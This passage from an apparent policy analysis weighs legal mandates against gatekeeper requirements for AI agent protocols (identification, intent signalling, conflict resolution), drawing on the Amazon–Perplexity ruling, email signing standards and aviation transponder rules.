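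*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and sent the case back to the district court. They did not rule on whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

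Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's analysis, notes that if the customer is the one who accesses the store, Amazon might be able to sue the customer instead. He sees no easy answer. Websites need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, but they will probably claim more than they need, and ordinary people could break rules they have never read.

The ruling may also affect how companies build agents. Ropes & Gray advises developers that the CFAA is less likely to be a problem if the user's device contacts the website than if the developer's servers do. Agents on the user's device are also the hardest for a website to recognise, so for now American developers have a legal reason to prefer the design that makes identification harder.

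Existing disclosure laws do little to change this, because they mainly protect people from mistaking software for a human. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are AI. Neither law clearly covers an agent that loads a shop's web page or negotiates with another company's agent, since it may not be communicating with a person.

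Governments are also working on standards. The US standards institute, NIST, started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 that includes identity among its subjects. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, but these mostly cover matters like risk management and record-keeping, not messages between different companies' agents.

Researchers broadly agree that agents should have traceable identities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, include traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They also say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched, which suggests that detailed legal requirements for intent signalling or conflict resolution would be premature.

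### A test for mandates

The case for a mandate depends first on who bears the harm that the protocol would prevent. If adopting it mostly protects the adopter, participants already have a reason to do so, as the glider pilots who bought FLARM did. If it protects others, as transponders on private aircraft protect airline passengers, too few participants will adopt it unless someone gives them an added incentive.

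A temporary subsidy or duty can be enough for a protocol with two-sided protection, but a protocol with one-sided protection needs a lasting one because participants can free ride.

A willing gatekeeper can often replace a law, and usually acts faster. Google and Yahoo gave bulk senders about four months' notice of their new requirements, while the proposed mandate for car radios lasted seven years without becoming a rule. But a gatekeeper will act only if it bears some of the harm or can profit from preventing it. Mail services had a reason to act because spam drives their users away.

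Hostile participants may ignore a duty to adopt a protocol, or comply and still cheat, as the New Hampshire caller did with a valid signature. If most of the danger comes from them, it is better to place duties on the companies that deal with them, such as payment networks and marketplaces, and to require customer checks in addition to signatures.

Finally, a mandate needs a standard that works. Email signing had been in use for years before Google and Yahoo required it, whereas the car radio still had a serious rival. A legal duty makes most sense when outsiders bear much of the harm, no gatekeeper will act, and a tested standard is available. A gatekeeper's requirement is easier to change than a law, so it can reasonably come a little earlier.

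| | Identification | Intent signalling | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly websites, merchants and operators whose agents others impersonate | Mostly the agents whose plans clash | Whoever loses the clash, and bystanders if it is physical |
| Type of protection | Two-sided, but one intermediary can check for many sites | Two-sided | One-sided if the resource's owner enforces the rule |
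| Gatekeeper | Payment networks, marketplaces and traffic filters | Marketplaces | The resource's owner, if it has one |
| Hostile participants | Can stay unsigned or sign with a new name | Can announce false plans | Can exploit agents that yield |
| Standard for AI agents | Signing is nearly ready, but delegation is not | Experimental | Experimental |
| Suitable instrument now | Access conditions for payments | Marketplace rules | Owner's rules, or law where there is no owner |

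Identification is the measure best suited to pressure from gatekeepers. Merchants and payment networks have a reason to act because they lose money to fraud, and the draft standard for signing is already in use. A payment network could require a valid signature on any agent's purchase above $1,000, which would affect a company whose agent buys servers but not someone whose agent orders a book. The network often can't recognise an agent running in the customer's own browser, so it would also need to ask customers to confirm large purchases.

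A general legal duty to sign would be harder to defend at present. Honest operators would be the first to comply, and many websites would use the signatures to turn them away. A narrower law against posing as another operator's agent would not burden honest operators. The case for a broader duty would be much stronger if most agent payments were still unsigned after two or three years of pressure from the networks. This should be measured by traffic, not by the number of products that support signing.

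The evidence does not support a general mandate for intent signalling. Agents with compatible aims need a shared format and enough partners that use it more than they need a mandate. When aims conflict, a mandate could favour one side. For example, a law that made purchasing agents reveal their budgets would mainly help sellers. A marketplace can still require announcements where they prevent waste, for example by accepting reservations only from agents that state a quantity and an expiry time.

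The case for a mandate is stronger when failing to coordinate puts people in physical danger. A drone operator that files no flight plan endangers other operators and people on the ground. Because outsiders bear much of the harm and a technical standard exists, requiring operators to share flight plans in busy airspace is justified.

The owner of a disputed resource can often resolve conflicts over it without a mandate, as the owner of the storage system could with Carol's edits. Similarly, a seller that takes one order at a time cannot sell the same server twice. Owners also have a reason to act, because they suffer if their systems fail.

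Nobody is in charge when two aircraft meet over open country or two delivery robots meet on a pavement, so the law may have to decide who yields. If each side chooses its own rule, the result can be as bad as the conflicting instructions at Überlingen. The law can decide who yields without prescribing a protocol. For example, it could require a robot to stop when another machine does not respond, which protects both machines even if only one obeys. Pilots' objections to the drone proposal suggest that such rules should not require anyone to yield to something they cannot detect.

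### Objections and possible remedies

A gatekeeper that can demand a safety protocol can also use that power against competitors. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, so it may have reasons besides safety to keep out Perplexity's. Control is also concentrated. Of the 119 sites in the merchant census that challenged or refused at least one of the declared programs, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could identify the filtering service at 91, and a single service accounted for 61 of those. A change in that service's settings could shut an agent out of a large part of the market.

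One remedy is to impose conditions only where they prevent serious harm. The FAA requires transponders around major airports but not everywhere aircraft land, and a gatekeeper could require signatures for payments but not for viewing product pages. It could also publish its criteria and admit any operator that meets them. The gatekeeper would then have less power, but it would still judge who qualifies. Operators would therefore need somewhere to appeal, and a law could create a more credible appeals process than the gatekeeper could.

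Early requirements can also lock in a poor standard. Web Bot Auth cannot yet revoke a stolen key or show what a user has authorised, and a law that named it now might make companies slower to adopt something better. A law could instead require a result, for example that merchants be able to verify who operates an agent before accepting payment. Some participants in the FAA's listening sessions on drones asked for the same approach because they feared rules tied to particular technologies would hold the industry back.

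As further protection, the duty could expire after, say, three years unless legislators renewed it. If a two-sided protocol had passed critical mass by then, letting the duty lapse would do little harm, because adopters would still benefit from using the protocol. A duty to adopt a one-sided protocol would probably need renewal. However, a company that expects the duty to lapse may do the minimum and wait.

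The burden on people who run their own agents is harder to deal with. If signing costs $200 a year, someone whose agent makes 100 purchases a year pays $2 per purchase. A large service that spends $100,000 a year and handles ten million purchases pays one cent per purchase. Strict rules could therefore push people to switch from agents they control to those of a few large companies and give up some privacy.

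It would help if the minimum requirements were cheap to meet. The FAA's planned portable transmitter would let a pilot keep right of way without buying a full ADS-B system, and a free credential showing only that a recognised issuer vouches for an agent could do the same for someone who runs one at home. Small operators could also be exempt, as Google exempts senders of fewer than 5,000 messages a day from its full rules. But if the threshold applied to each web address, a large operator could stay below it by splitting its traffic among many addresses. Whoever enforced the exemption would have to know which addresses had the same owner, and many people who run their own agents would rather not reveal that.
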